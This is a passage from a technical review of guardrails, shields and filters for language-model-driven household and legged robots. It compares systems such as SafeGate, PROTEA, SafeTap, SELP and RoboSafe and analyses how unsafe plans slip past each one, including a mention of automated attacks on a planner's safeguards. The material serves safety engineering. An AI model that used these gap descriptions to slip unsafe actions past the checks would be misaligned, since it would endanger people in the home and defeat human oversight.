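SafeGate's model searches for hazards using a 12-cell grid of three levels of context and four types of hazard. It considers the command by itself, then adds the scene, then adds information about the user. At each level it checks for physical harm, psychological harm such as fear or loss of privacy, demands beyond the robot's abilities, and dangers that remain after the task, such as an object someone could trip over. SafeGate adapts these categories from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and ISO 12100, a general standard for machinery.

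One example command is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The command alone implies a risk of scalding. The scene might add another hazard, such as toys on the floor, and the user profile might not give the daughter's age. The model is instructed to report such missing details as unknown instead of assuming they are harmless. It also estimates how severe each hazard is, whether the robot can prevent it, and how certain the identification is.

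SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people, which specifies the conditions that prevent it. A template for hot drinks might require a lid on the cup before the robot moves. The gate goes through the following conditions in order and stops at the first that applies:

| Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard has a template, but prevention is impossible | reject |
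| A severe hazard has a template, but it is unclear whether prevention is possible | defer and ask the user |
| A hazard has no template | defer until someone writes one |
| Critical information is missing | defer and ask the user |
| A critical hazard has a template, but its identification is uncertain | defer and ask the user |
| None of the above | accept |

If everything else is in order, SafeGate asks about the missing age and can run the hazard analysis again with the answer. Once the gate accepts a command, the planner receives the templates' conditions as constraints in its prompt. A verifier then simulates the plan and checks it against those constraints. If the plan still doesn't comply after a fixed number of repairs, SafeGate changes its verdict to reject.

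SafeGate's main advantage over a fixed rulebook is that when it has no template for a hazard, it defers the command and requests a new entry. This works only if the model has listed the hazard, because the last row of the table accepts any command that the other rows don't stop. The gate's fixed rules also depend on the model's estimates. If the model rates an unpreventable hazard as moderate when it should be high, the first row doesn't apply and the command may go through.

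The model's judgement also matters for deferrals. Obi and colleagues' benchmark includes ambiguous commands for which the right response is to ask for more information. SafeGate deferred on 28.3% of these. GPT-4o, prompted only to choose among the same three verdicts, deferred on 91.3%, but it also deferred on nearly half of the safe commands. Obi and colleagues think SafeGate's structured analysis resolved many of the ambiguities, but they say its deferrals need further work.

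SafeGate accepts or rejects a command as a whole. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) presents a multi-agent system, RuleGraph, that checks safety at several stages and discards only the unsafe part of an instruction. A robot told to clear the table and put the phone in the sink could still clear the table.

### Judging the plan without written rules

If a model can identify a danger well enough to write a formula for it, there may be little reason to make it write the formula. A formula can refer only to the functions and places that the robot's software provides, so it leaves out anything else the model has detected. A learned judge takes the plan and the scene and returns a verdict directly, so nobody has to maintain a library of rules. Replacing the judge with a better model could improve every verdict at once.

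Altaweel and colleagues built PROTEA on this idea. Household plans are hard to judge, they argue, because a home contains many objects irrelevant to the task and the steps that together cause harm may be far apart. In their example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless steps in between. A rule could catch this only if its writer had thought to track what each cup had held.

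PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the scene description. It then checks the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the action, the current state of the scene, the earlier actions and a list of valid actions, and labels the action malicious or not. If the action passes, a second call to a language model predicts how it changes the scene, and the system stores the result for the next step. A plan of 20 steps can therefore need 40 model calls, whereas RoboGuard makes one for each check. The second call does the same job as the simulation in SafeGate's verifier, but if the model predicts a change wrongly, the judge assesses the following steps against an incorrect description of the scene.

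To test it, the team wrote 91 harmful behaviours and inserted them into 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator. The behaviours range from putting paper on a lit stove to pouring detergent into a drinking glass and then into a coffee maker. The harmful steps are consecutive in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones.

They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that gives the judge the whole plan and the full scene at once. *Precision* is the share of flagged plans that really are harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags. For the three strongest judges, the results were:

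| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

These models did well with the simple method but worse when they worked step by step. With PROTEA, about 31% of the plans that Grok-3-mini flagged were harmless. Altaweel and colleagues found that the judges treated ordinary actions, such as walking towards a bin, as suspicious when they assessed each action in isolation. The judges also classified wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as harmful. A judge that gives 20 verdicts on a plan also has 20 chances to raise a false alarm.

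Given the whole plan, the other three judges had a recall of 0.787 (Llama 3.3 70B), 0.532 (Mixtral 8x22B) and 0.507 (Phi-4), so Phi-4 missed almost half of the harmful plans. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on the medium and hard cases, and the full step-by-step method helped these models most. Altaweel and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model. A designer who replaces the judge would therefore have to test the method again, which takes away some of the convenience of not writing rules.

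All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and the better ones already caught most of the harmful plans without any rules about bleach or stoves. However, people had thought of the harmful behaviours and written them down, so the test doesn't show how judges handle dangers that nobody foresaw, where they are supposed to have the advantage over rules. Each judge also assessed each plan only once per method, so the results don't show how often a judge would change its verdict on the same plan. Such inconsistency was the engineers' original complaint about foundation models.

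A judge can also work from images. Lu and colleagues report that in a cluttered room, an untrained vision-language model can overlook the metal cutlery on a plate or call any microwave dangerous, whatever is inside. They attribute both failures to a lack of visual focus rather than knowledge, and one of their experiments supports this. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters identified a risk in 66.67% of unsafe scenes. Listing safety principles in its prompt raised the figure to 71.26%, while drawing boxes around the relevant objects instead raised it to 84.71%.

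HomeGuard is trained to locate the relevant objects before it gives a verdict. Its training data include pairs of edited photographs that differ only in the hazard, such as one with a metal bowl in a microwave and one with a ceramic bowl. The larger version of HomeGuard flagged 90.98% of unsafe scenes, compared with 66.67% for AgentSpec, which the HomeGuard team implemented on a model without this training. The test scenes came from the same process as the training scenes, which favours HomeGuard, but it also beat that version of AgentSpec by 6 to 28 percentage points on four benchmarks made by other people.

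HomeGuard's explanation matched the real hazard in only 74.90% of the unsafe scenes, so some of its correct rejections came with the wrong reason. This matters if the planner has to try again. If the hazard is a metal bowl in the microwave but the explanation names a nearby cloth, the planner will move the cloth and leave the bowl inside. HomeGuard also still depends on written rules. Its training data was built around 33 safety principles, drawn partly from occupational safety standards, so people's rules shaped the judge even though nobody can find them in its weights.

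### Who checks the model's rules

The safety chip worked better when an expert had corrected its formulas. RoboGuard and RoboSafe generate their rules while the robot is working, when no expert has time to read them. But because each rule is a formula or a piece of code, an investigator can later find which condition was wrong. A learned judge provides at most an explanation, which may not describe the actual cause of its verdict.

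A second model could check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. In the RoboGuard experiments, GPT-4o was both the planner and the root of trust, the model that writes the safety formulas. Keeping user commands away from the root of trust protects it from manipulation but doesn't fill gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge. If the planner doesn't classify a hammer as dangerous, the root of trust may not either. RoboSafe's pairing of GPT-4o with Gemini reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

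One way to limit the damage is to let the model add rules but not remove any. In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), which concerns robots that give physical care, people define hard constraints in advance, including joint limits and a minimum distance from people, and software enforces them in every context. A language model picks out the parts of the scene that matter for the task, and the system derives further constraints on how the robot should carry it out. A mistake by the model can therefore leave the robot without a sensible precaution, but it can't switch off the minimum distance.

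The rule against running a microwave with metal inside should be a hard constraint, because doing so is dangerous in any kitchen and a model doesn't need to work that out each time. The robot may still need a model to tell whether the bowl is metal.

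## The case for correcting or constraining the output instead of rejecting it

A checker that can only accept or reject outputs leaves the robot without an action after each rejection. A delivery robot can wait in a corridor while its model generates another action, but a four-legged robot in mid-stride needs a new command every few hundredths of a second. Having no command may be as dangerous for it as having a bad one.

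Rejecting an output also discards its valid parts. If a model proposes that a robot trot left slightly too fast for the ground, only the speed is wrong, and a checker could lower it and keep the rest. The checker could also remove forbidden options while the model is generating the plan, so that the model never completes a forbidden one. Either method avoids having to run the model again, possibly several times.

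### A shield for a four-legged robot

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, built a shield, the kind of checker that replaces unsafe actions, for a simulated four-legged robot that follows commands in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates a command such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a string of 17 bits:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | which feet are on the ground now |
| 4–7 | which feet are on the ground next |
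| 8–9 | gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop |
| 10–13 | speed, from 0 to 15 |
| 14 | turn left or right |
| 15 | crouch |
| 16 | jump |

Another 20 bits hold the sensor readings, which cover the type of ground, the slope, nearby obstacles, the wind, the battery and any outside disturbance. In total, there are 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible readings. Both numbers are finite, so software can work out a response to every combination before the robot starts.

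The rules are in LTL, extended with comparisons between numbers. The rule about speed on slippery ground is:

G [ terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3 ]

Other rules forbid galloping on steep slopes and jumping when the battery is low, and require the robot to eventually return to a walk after a disturbance.

The next stage, shield synthesis, treats these rules as a game between the environment and the shield. In each round the environment can produce any sensor reading, and the shield picks an action. The shield wins if the rules always hold. If it has a strategy that wins whatever the readings, the software stores that strategy as a table that gives an output for each combination of internal state, reading and proposed action. The internal state records relevant history, which allows rules such as "stop if the robot has been slipping for several steps". If no such strategy exists, the designer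 has to relax a rule or assume limits on the environment, for instance that the slope changes by at most two levels per step.

Suppose the robot is on slippery ground and the user says "gallop forward quickly". The translation might be a gallop at speed 12. The shield looks up this action, finds that it breaks both the speed rule and a rule against galloping on slippery ground, and substitutes another:

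| Field | Proposed | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Gait | gallop | trot |
| Speed | 12 (1100 in binary) | 3 (0011) |
| Turn, crouch, jump | as commanded | unchanged |

The foot patterns also change, since a trotting robot puts its feet down in diagonal pairs. Claude, given a separate prompt, then tells the user that galloping on this ground could make the robot unstable. A fiftieth of a second later, the shield repeats the lookup with new readings.

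The synthesis guarantees that the replacement obeys the rules, but doesn't by itself guarantee that it resembles what the user asked for. A shield that replaced every violating command with "walk at speed 0, don't jump" would satisfy all the rules mentioned so far. Rodríguez and Sánchez intend their shield to preserve the command where possible, but the designer has to build that preference into the function that picks the replacement.

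The robot's whole controller could have been synthesised in the same way, but this option was rejected because a formal model of terrain and foot contact would be too crude or too large to use, or would make the robot far too cautious. The language model therefore still controls how the robot moves, and the shield intervenes only when a rule requires it.

Their tests covered four types of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 20 simulated seconds per scenario and about 50 changes of terrain. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human commands and 560 times when a language model did the planning. With the shield, there were no violations. Like the safety chip's scores of 100%, this result was almost inevitable, because the simulator supplied its readings in exactly the format the software had built the shield to use.

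The cost in time is more informative. The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds of a 20-millisecond control step, which is believable for a table lookup. (The figure for the translation, 3.58 milliseconds, is surprisingly low for a call to a model as large as Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

The shield's effect on the task is harder to judge. Under strange commands such as "show us how nervous you are", it lowered average speed from 10.95 to 7.08, about 35%. It intervened at an average rate of 7.05%. If that is a share of control steps, it changed about 70 actions per scenario, while the robots without a shield committed fewer than one violation per scenario. The two counts may not be directly comparable, since a long unsafe gallop could count as a single violation. Still, it is unclear how many of the corrections were necessary, and the experiments didn't measure whether the robot got where it was going.

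When Rodríguez and Sánchez passed the explanations back to the planning model, as the safety chip does, repeated unsafe proposals fell from an average of 42 per robot type to 17.

### Removing forbidden steps while the model writes the plan

A language model writes a plan piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities so that the model can't choose a piece that breaks a rule. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses it for drones that must visit rooms in a permitted order and for arms that move coloured blocks into boxes. Obi and colleagues later used SELP as a baseline for SafeGate.

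Like the safety chip, SELP starts by translating an English command into LTL, but it chooses the formula by vote instead of asking an expert to check it. A language model first explains and paraphrases the command in 20 ways, and a translation model then writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase, 200 in total. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, as "never A" and "not eventually A" do, so a program sorts them into groups of logically equivalent formulas. SELP takes its formula from the largest group.

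One of the example commands is "once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B". Most of the translations shown include G(A → X B), where X means "at the next step". One is F(A ∧ F B), which means "visit A, and visit B at some later point". It makes A compulsory and allows other steps between A and B, and it is discarded in the vote.

Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone commands and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the blocks. If the translation model's errors were independent, a majority of 200 votes at those starting accuracies would practically never be wrong. The remaining errors therefore probably come from commands that the model mistranslates the same way most of the time, and more votes wouldn't fix them.

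SELP converts the winning formula into an automaton and consults it during planning. Suppose the rule is not to visit A before B, and the planner gives these probabilities for the first destination:

| Destination | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The planner first picks A. The automaton can't reach an accepting state after A, so SELP sets the probability of A to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.25, their sum. The planner picks again and gets B.

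This is still a kind of rejection, but it affects only one step of the plan and happens during the model's sampling. The model doesn't have to read an explanation and start again, and it can't repeat the forbidden step at that point in the plan. With 12 rooms to choose from, it can fail at most 11 times before it finds a permitted one, if one exists.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues tested SELP on 500 tasks of each kind, with one to five constraints per task. They call a plan safe if it satisfies the whole task specification, and complete if it finishes the job, whether or not it meets the constraints.

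| Planner | Drone: safe | Drone: complete | Drone: planning time | Blocks: safe | Blocks: complete | Blocks: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 37.6% | 78.2% | 2.2 s | 30.8% | 66.0% | 4.1 s |
| Safety chip with GPT-4 | 84.4% | 91.8% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 86.2% | 52.3 s |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 95.4% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 88.4% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without planner training | 77.8% | 84.6% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 87.0% | 11.9 s |
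| SELP | 95.2% | 100% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 99.4% | 7.6 s |

The comparison with the safety chip favours SELP because SELP's planner, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was trained on about 30,000 or more example plans for each kind of task, while GPT-4 was not. Without that training, SELP was less safe than the chip on the drone tasks but safer on the block tasks. However, Llama 2 was a very weak planner without it, and produced safe plans in only 5.2% of drone tasks and 3.0% of block tasks when it worked alone.

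The cleaner comparison is between SELP with and without constrained decoding. The constraint raised the share of safe plans by 14.4 percentage points for the drone tasks and 24 points for the block tasks. It also roughly doubled planning time and made the drone's safe routes about 8% slower to fly. It isn't clear whether the planning times include the 200 translations.

Wrong formulas are the obvious explanation for the plans that were still unsafe, because a plan can't violate the formula that the decoder enforces. But they may not explain all of them, since SELP mistranslated 2% of drone commands and produced unsafe plans for 4.8% of drone tasks.

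Another weakness of SELP's check is that it removes only steps from which no valid plan can follow, so it keeps a step even when nearly every continuation is invalid or absurd. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) multiplies each step's probability by the share of its likely continuations that satisfy the rules. Suppose the model gives step A a probability of 0.7 and step B 0.3, but only 10% of the likely continuations after A satisfy the rules, compared with 90% after B. The products are 0.07 for A and 0.27 for B, so B's probability rises to 79% after normalization. With this kind of decoding, Llama 3 8B did better at ordering household actions in the VirtualHome simulator than every model on the benchmark's leaderboard, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o and o1-preview are old models now, but Llama 3 8B is older and smaller than either.

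Constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, so it suits models that a robot's maker can run on its own computers better than models available only over the internet.

### Bending a motion command

Vision-language-action models produce movements, which have no list of next words to strike out. Here engineers can use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's surroundings that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For collisions, h can be the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. At every step a filter solves a small optimisation problem:

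minimise ‖u − u_model‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here u_model is the model's command, u is the command the robot will execute, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The function α limits how fast the gripper may approach. With α(h) = 10h, the gripper can approach at up to 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 2 centimetres away, and not at all at contact. If the model commands 0.5 metres per second straight towards a bottle, the filter does nothing at 10 centimetres and cuts the speed to 0.2 metres per second at 2 centimetres. The filter doesn't change any sideways part of the command, so the gripper can move past the bottle.

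*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds such a filter, called AEGIS, to the model π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the obstacle most likely to be in the way, once, at the start. AEGIS encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the share with the task completed from 57.8% to 67.5%. Each correction took 0.356 milliseconds. The paper attributes the higher completion rate to the reduction in collisions, since an obstacle that the arm knocks over may hide the object the robot is supposed to pick up.

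Their theorem rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose both. Nearly a third of episodes still had a collision, because the vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the ellipsoid was too small or in the wrong place, or another part of the arm hit something.

Observing the scene only once also doesn't work when objects move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds moving obstacles to the same benchmark and introduces KNOWS, a filter that updates their positions at every step. The filter has to treat the object the robot is reaching for differently from everything else, or the robot could never grasp anything. KNOWS identifies that object using one of π0.5's attention heads, a component that shows which parts of the image the model is using.

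Averaged over the four groups of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot with no filter had a collision in 76% of episodes and completed the task without one in 21%. With a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, the figures were 71% and 26%, and with KNOWS they were 27% and 56%. KNOWS takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, mostly for perception. If no safe command exists, KNOWS makes an emergency stop, so the robot can still end up without an action.

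### Safe corrections that fail the task

In one of the four groups with moving obstacles, KNOWS reduced collisions from 84.5% to 29% of episodes and raised collision-free successes from 14.5% to 54.5%. Completed tasks fell overall from 86.5% to 66.5%, but most of the tasks completed without the filter had involved a collision.

AEGIS had a similar problem with long tasks, where completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a correction can move the arm to a position that was rare in the model's training data, such as higher above the table than usual. The model may then behave erratically and never return to the task. AEGIS changes each proposed command as little as possible, but it optimises only one step at a time, and small changes add up over hundreds of steps.

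Many of these models also plan several actions at once, as a chunk. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that filtering each action separately works poorly for them, and corrects the whole chunk instead. In its test on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle and finished the task.

Sometimes a filter blocks the task itself. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that keeps a robot from spilling a bag's contents by stopping it from lifting the bag. The paper attributes part of the problem to training filters on yes-or-no labels of failure. Such a filter can't distinguish a slightly risky movement from a very risky one until the last moment, when gentle corrections are no longer possible.

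### Rules that the action space can't express

The gallop was easy to correct because separate bits encode gait and speed, and because 3 is plainly the closest permitted speed to 12. The closest safe action to "turn on the microwave" is much less clear when there is a fork inside. The robot could take out the fork, leave the microwave off or ask its owner. SELP takes whichever permitted step the model assigns a high probability, so the correction still depends on the model that made the mistake.

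A barrier function based on distance can't express the microwave rule, since nothing in the gripper's velocity indicates that the fork is metal. Rodríguez and Sánchez think their shield could work with a vision-language-action model if the model exposed a discrete action interface that people can interpret, which models that output only motor commands don't. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) partly addresses this by applying temporal rules to continuous quantities, though someone still has to define those quantities. Its method changes the model's distribution over actions as little as possible while reaching a chosen level of compliance.

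*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a design in which barrier functions run in a fast loop while language models interpret the rules about once a second. It also criticises barrier functions for "rigid over-refusal". Another review, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), notes that the guarantees of barrier functions, like RoboGuard's, hold only for the constraint and interface the designer has encoded.

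### When the rule is wrong

A wrong correction is easier to overlook than a wrong rejection of a safe plan, which stops the robot and gives somebody a reason to investigate. If a sensor classifies a dry, shiny floor as slippery, SafeTap's robot trots across it at speed 3 and arrives late, and its owner may assume that the robot is normally that slow. The explanations help if somebody reads them, and a log of corrections would show that the shield keeps intervening in the same hallway.

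Constrained decoding can hide a mistake even better, because the forbidden step never appears in the plan. If SELP's vote selects "don't visit B before A" when the user said "don't visit A before B", the decoder will remove the correct first step and produce a plan in the wrong order. The automaton is built from the same mistaken formula, so it will accept that plan.

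## Errors that the rules do not cover

The microwave rule describes a state of the kitchen, so it rejects every plan that would run the microwave with a fork inside, whether the robot is heating lunch or tidying up. The rule's author doesn't have to foresee how metal will get into the microwave. A rule can therefore catch unforeseen mistakes, as long as they lead to a harm that its author anticipated. Critics of fixed rules doubt that anyone can list all the harms.

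A rule-writer can avoid this by listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, as AgentSpec's pouring rule does for objects that may get wet. But nobody could list everything a household robot may do, so most rules forbid particular things and allow everything else.

### How a bad plan gets past the rules

A miss can have at least five causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause of the miss | Household example | What could have prevented it |
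|---|---|---|
| No rule exists | The robot microwaves an egg in its shell, and the rules mention only metal | another rule |
| The world model lacks a fact | The robot heats a bowl of soup with a spoon at the bottom, out of the camera's sight | better perception, or a question |
| The danger lies in the sequence | The robot turns on the toaster, puts a tomato in the cabinet and finishes with the toaster still on | a rule that takes earlier steps into account |
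| The command leaves something out | The robot has to bring a bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, and nobody has said what is in the bottle | a question |
| The name is valid but the object is wrong | The robot has to turn on a washing machine, finds none and turns on the shower | a comparison of the plan with the command |

The toaster example is one of the test tasks in *RoboSafe*, and the bottle example comes from Obi and colleagues. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that chose the shower.

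More rules would prevent the egg error, and also the toaster error if they can refer to earlier steps. They would not help with the spoon, which the metal rule already covers. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in RoboGuard, which can fail if its map is badly wrong. A rule against turning on the shower would make no sense, since that is normally harmless and is a mistake here only because someone asked for the washing machine.

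### Invented objects and wrong ones

The simplest guard against hallucination is a vocabulary check, which compares every object and state in the model's output with lists for the current scene. The check rejects anything that isn't on the lists, so nobody has to predict what the model will hallucinate.

Chakraborty and colleagues define hallucination in much the same way. In their tests, a model receives a task and a list of objects, each with its present state and the states it could take. It then writes the goals of the task in a logical format. The output contains a hallucination if it names

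an object o ∉ O, or a state s ∉ S(o)

where O is the set of objects in the scene and S(o) is the set of states that object o can take.

For a task about laying a table, one model set the goal that a chair should be "arranged". The list allows a chair to be clean, free, grabbed or occupied, so two lookups are enough to reject the goal. Another output gave a coffee filter the state "inside coffee_maker". A vocabulary check rejects that too, although the model had the right idea and only wrote it in the wrong form. (The format has a separate field for relations between two objects.)

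To provoke hallucinations, the team changed ordinary prompts from two household simulators so that the task and the scene didn't match. In some of the 2,574 new prompts, the task mentioned an object that wasn't there, or the scene lacked an object that the task needed. In others, the scene used a synonym for the object's name. The most extreme change replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. For example, the robot might be told to put soap in a washing machine when the scene contained only a table and a plate, in which case the right response is to produce no plan.

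These are the results for five of the larger models in one of the simulators, VirtualHome:

| Model | Invented objects, ordinary prompt | Invented objects, unrelated scene | No plan, among outputs without invented names, unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 37.6% | 18.99% |
| Mistral Large | 1.6% | 47.1% | 17.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 36.0% | 43.30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 14.4% | 66.44% |
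| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 6.0% | 73.71% |

The two middle columns show what share of the objects each model named were not in the scene. A vocabulary check would catch all of these. The last column covers outputs that the check would pass because they name only objects in the scene. Mistral Large still produced a plan in about 83% of these cases, although the scene contained nothing the task required. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 26%.

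Some plans replace a missing object with one that is present. When asked to pick up a cat and stroke it, one model output a note that there was no cat, followed by the goal of picking up a pair of trousers. When asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, another output the goal of removing the dust from a bed and a door. A vocabulary check accepts these goals because every name and state in them is valid.

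When the scene lacked only one of the objects a task needed, the same five models withheld a plan in 2.65% to 20.04% of the outputs that contained no invented names. Chakraborty and colleagues treat the rest as failures. That seems too strict in some cases, since a robot without soap could still load the washing machine.

A vocabulary check can also reject a good plan. If the scene lists a "pail" and the model writes "bucket", the lookup fails even though the robot would have picked up the right object. But a lookup always rejects an object that isn't on the list, while a model's own reasoning can end up including it. In one test, a small reasoning model's output stated that the washing machine wasn't on the list, but added it to the goals anyway on the grounds that the task implied one.

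All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the team designed the prompts to cause errors. The rates are much lower for ordinary prompts. However, the distinction between invented and misused objects doesn't depend on the model's age.

### When the command itself is wrong

Sometimes the false reference comes from the user, who may ask for a piano that the house doesn't have. For *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak wrote 206 commands for a robot in a simulated flat of 96 square metres. Forty named something absent, and the paper calls these hallucination scenarios even though the model hasn't invented anything. Another 30 wrongly paired real things, such as a refrigerator with the bedroom, and 41 were ambiguous, such as "go to the chair".

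Their framework asks GPT-5.4-mini to score each command from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, absent objects and conflict with the map. Fixed thresholds then determine whether the robot executes the command, asks for clarification or rejects it. They compared this with planners that used the same model without the scores, and with a simple lookup that used no model:

| Method | Rejected absent objects | Rejected wrong combinations | Asked about ambiguous commands |
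|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the nearest object | 82.5% | 13.33% | 0% |
| Model with a list of objects | 67.5% | 86.67% | 78.05% |
| Model with tools for searching the map | 92.5% | 86.67% | 58.54% |
| Risk scores and thresholds | 82.5% | 96.67% | 87.80% |

The lookup sends the robot to the nearest object of the type named in the command, and stops if it finds none. That was enough to match the full framework on commands that name absent objects. But the lookup ignores rooms, so a command about the refrigerator in the bedroom sends the robot to whichever refrigerator is nearest. Both names in that command are valid, so a checker can reject it only by comparing the relation between them with the map.

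A rule could easily make that comparison if the command were already in the form In(refrigerator, bedroom). The language model turns the user's sentence into something that can be compared, so its advantage over the lookup is large for wrong combinations. The framework's advantage over the other two planners is small, since it rejected 29 of the 30 commands and they rejected 26. The framework also failed to execute 17 of 61 valid multi-step commands, and the benchmark covers a single home that doesn't change.

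The thresholds can create misses of their own. The framework combines the three scores into an overall risk:

R = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × absent objects + 0.3 × conflict

The fixed rule passes a command to the planner if the combined score R is at most 0.3 and no individual score is above its own limit, which is 0.85 for conflict. If the model gives a command a conflict score of 0.8 and zero for the rest, R is 0.24 and the command passes. The rule has then let through a serious problem that the model detected, though the planner may still decline the command.

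### Dangers that depend on the scene or earlier steps

*RoboSafe* tests hazards that a list of objects can't reveal, such as the fork in the microwave. It runs three planning agents, all based on GPT-4o, in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. It compares several guardrails on tasks from SafeAgentBench, the benchmark that AgentSpec's rules were written for. A refusal counts as correct only if the guardrail also gives the right reason, so a guardrail can't score by stopping the robot at random.

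Averaged over the three agents, the results were:

| Guardrail | Contextual hazards correctly refused | Contextual hazards carried out | Sequence tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33% | 84.11% | 10.00% |
| AgentSpec | 25.33% | 66.22% | 9.33% |
| ThinkSafe | 86.67% | 7.56% | 6.00% |
| RoboSafe | 89.89% | 4.78% | 36.67% |

AgentSpec's low score of 25.33% describes one rule set as one team applied it and can't be taken as the coverage of hand-written rules in general. The original AgentSpec paper had reported that, with its 12 rules, the robot carried out no risky instructions from the same benchmark. Both evaluations used the same rule language, so the difference probably comes from the rules people wrote in it, although the agents and the scoring may also have played a part.

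RoboSafe also had some help from the benchmark. Its eight initial examples came from a part of SafeAgentBench that the team had set aside for that purpose, so the kinds of hazard in the test were not necessarily new to it. The examples alone don't explain its lead. The team also gave eight such examples to GuardAgent, a guardrail for software agents that they adapted to robots, and it correctly refused only 33.00% of the contextual hazards.

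ThinkSafe uses a language model to judge each action and needs no rules about particular objects. It recognised nearly as many contextual hazards as RoboSafe, but it also blocked most of the safe tasks. A model's general knowledge therefore provided most of the coverage of these hazards, and RoboSafe's executable conditions seem to have mattered more for telling safe tasks from unsafe ones.

None of the guardrails did well on sequences such as the toaster task. RoboSafe did better than the others, partly because it can insert a missing step, but the agents still produced a safe plan for little more than a third of the tasks.

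The score requires the agent to produce a complete plan that meets every timing constraint, and agents often fail at long tasks for reasons unrelated to safety, so RoboSafe did not necessarily miss nearly two thirds of the dangers. ThinkSafe scored lower than having no guardrail because it blocked harmless steps, which prevented the agent from finishing. A fairer measure of misses would take only the plans that contained a sequence hazard and count how many the guardrail accepted.

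### Dangers in what nobody said

Obi and colleagues ran 30 hazardous scenarios in the AI2-THOR simulator, in three groups of ten. In the first group, the danger came from a combination of action, object, place and person, none of which was dangerous alone. In the second, the command and the scene lacked a fact needed to judge the risk. In the third, the scenarios ended without incident but left something dangerous behind, as when a robot puts a box down at the top of the stairs.

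SafeGate stopped all 30 scenarios. RoboGuard authorised 28, including every scenario in the last two groups. SELP, the planner that removes forbidden steps while the model writes the plan, stopped most of the scenarios with dangerous after-effects but authorised all ten with missing information. SELP takes its constraints from the wording of the command, and "bring the bottle to the person" contains no constraint that a plan could violate.

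RoboGuard and SELP also cannot ask questions. They can only accept or reject, and they have no grounds for rejecting an ordinary command about a bottle. A rule requiring the robot to identify a bottle's contents before handing it over would solve this case, but someone would have to think of that rule and of the equivalent ones for jars, tablets and unlabelled boxes.

The comparison favors SafeGate in several ways. Every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused all commands would have done just as well. The groups also resemble SafeGate's own method, which makes the model look for after-effects and report missing information. RoboGuard was designed for a robot that drives around and inspects things, so its design did not cover most of the hazards of carrying a bottle to someone. In that sense, the scenarios tested RoboGuard on unforeseen hazards, and it did very badly. SafeGate had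 no comparable test, since the same team wrote its first templates.

SafeGate's perfect score on missing information is also hard to reconcile with its result on Obi and colleagues' larger benchmark, where it deferred on fewer than a third of the ambiguous commands. Ten scenarios are too few to show which result is more typical.

In both the RoboSafe and SafeGate comparisons, the team that built the winning system also ran the tests and set up the competing systems. Most research papers compare systems this way, so it isn't a sign of bad faith. But a team knows its own system best and has less reason to spend time improving a competitor's rules.

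### Gaps in rules that a model writes

In RoboGuard, the model that turns general rules into local formulas has to predict what could go wrong. To measure how much its success depends on step-by-step reasoning, Ravichandran and colleagues tested a variant without that reasoning, in which the model wrote its formulas directly from the rules and the map.

The tests of the variants used simulated offices and commands that an automated attacker had devised to get past the planner's own safeguards. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

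| RoboGuard's model | Unsafe commands that succeeded, temperature 0 | Unsafe commands that succeeded, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
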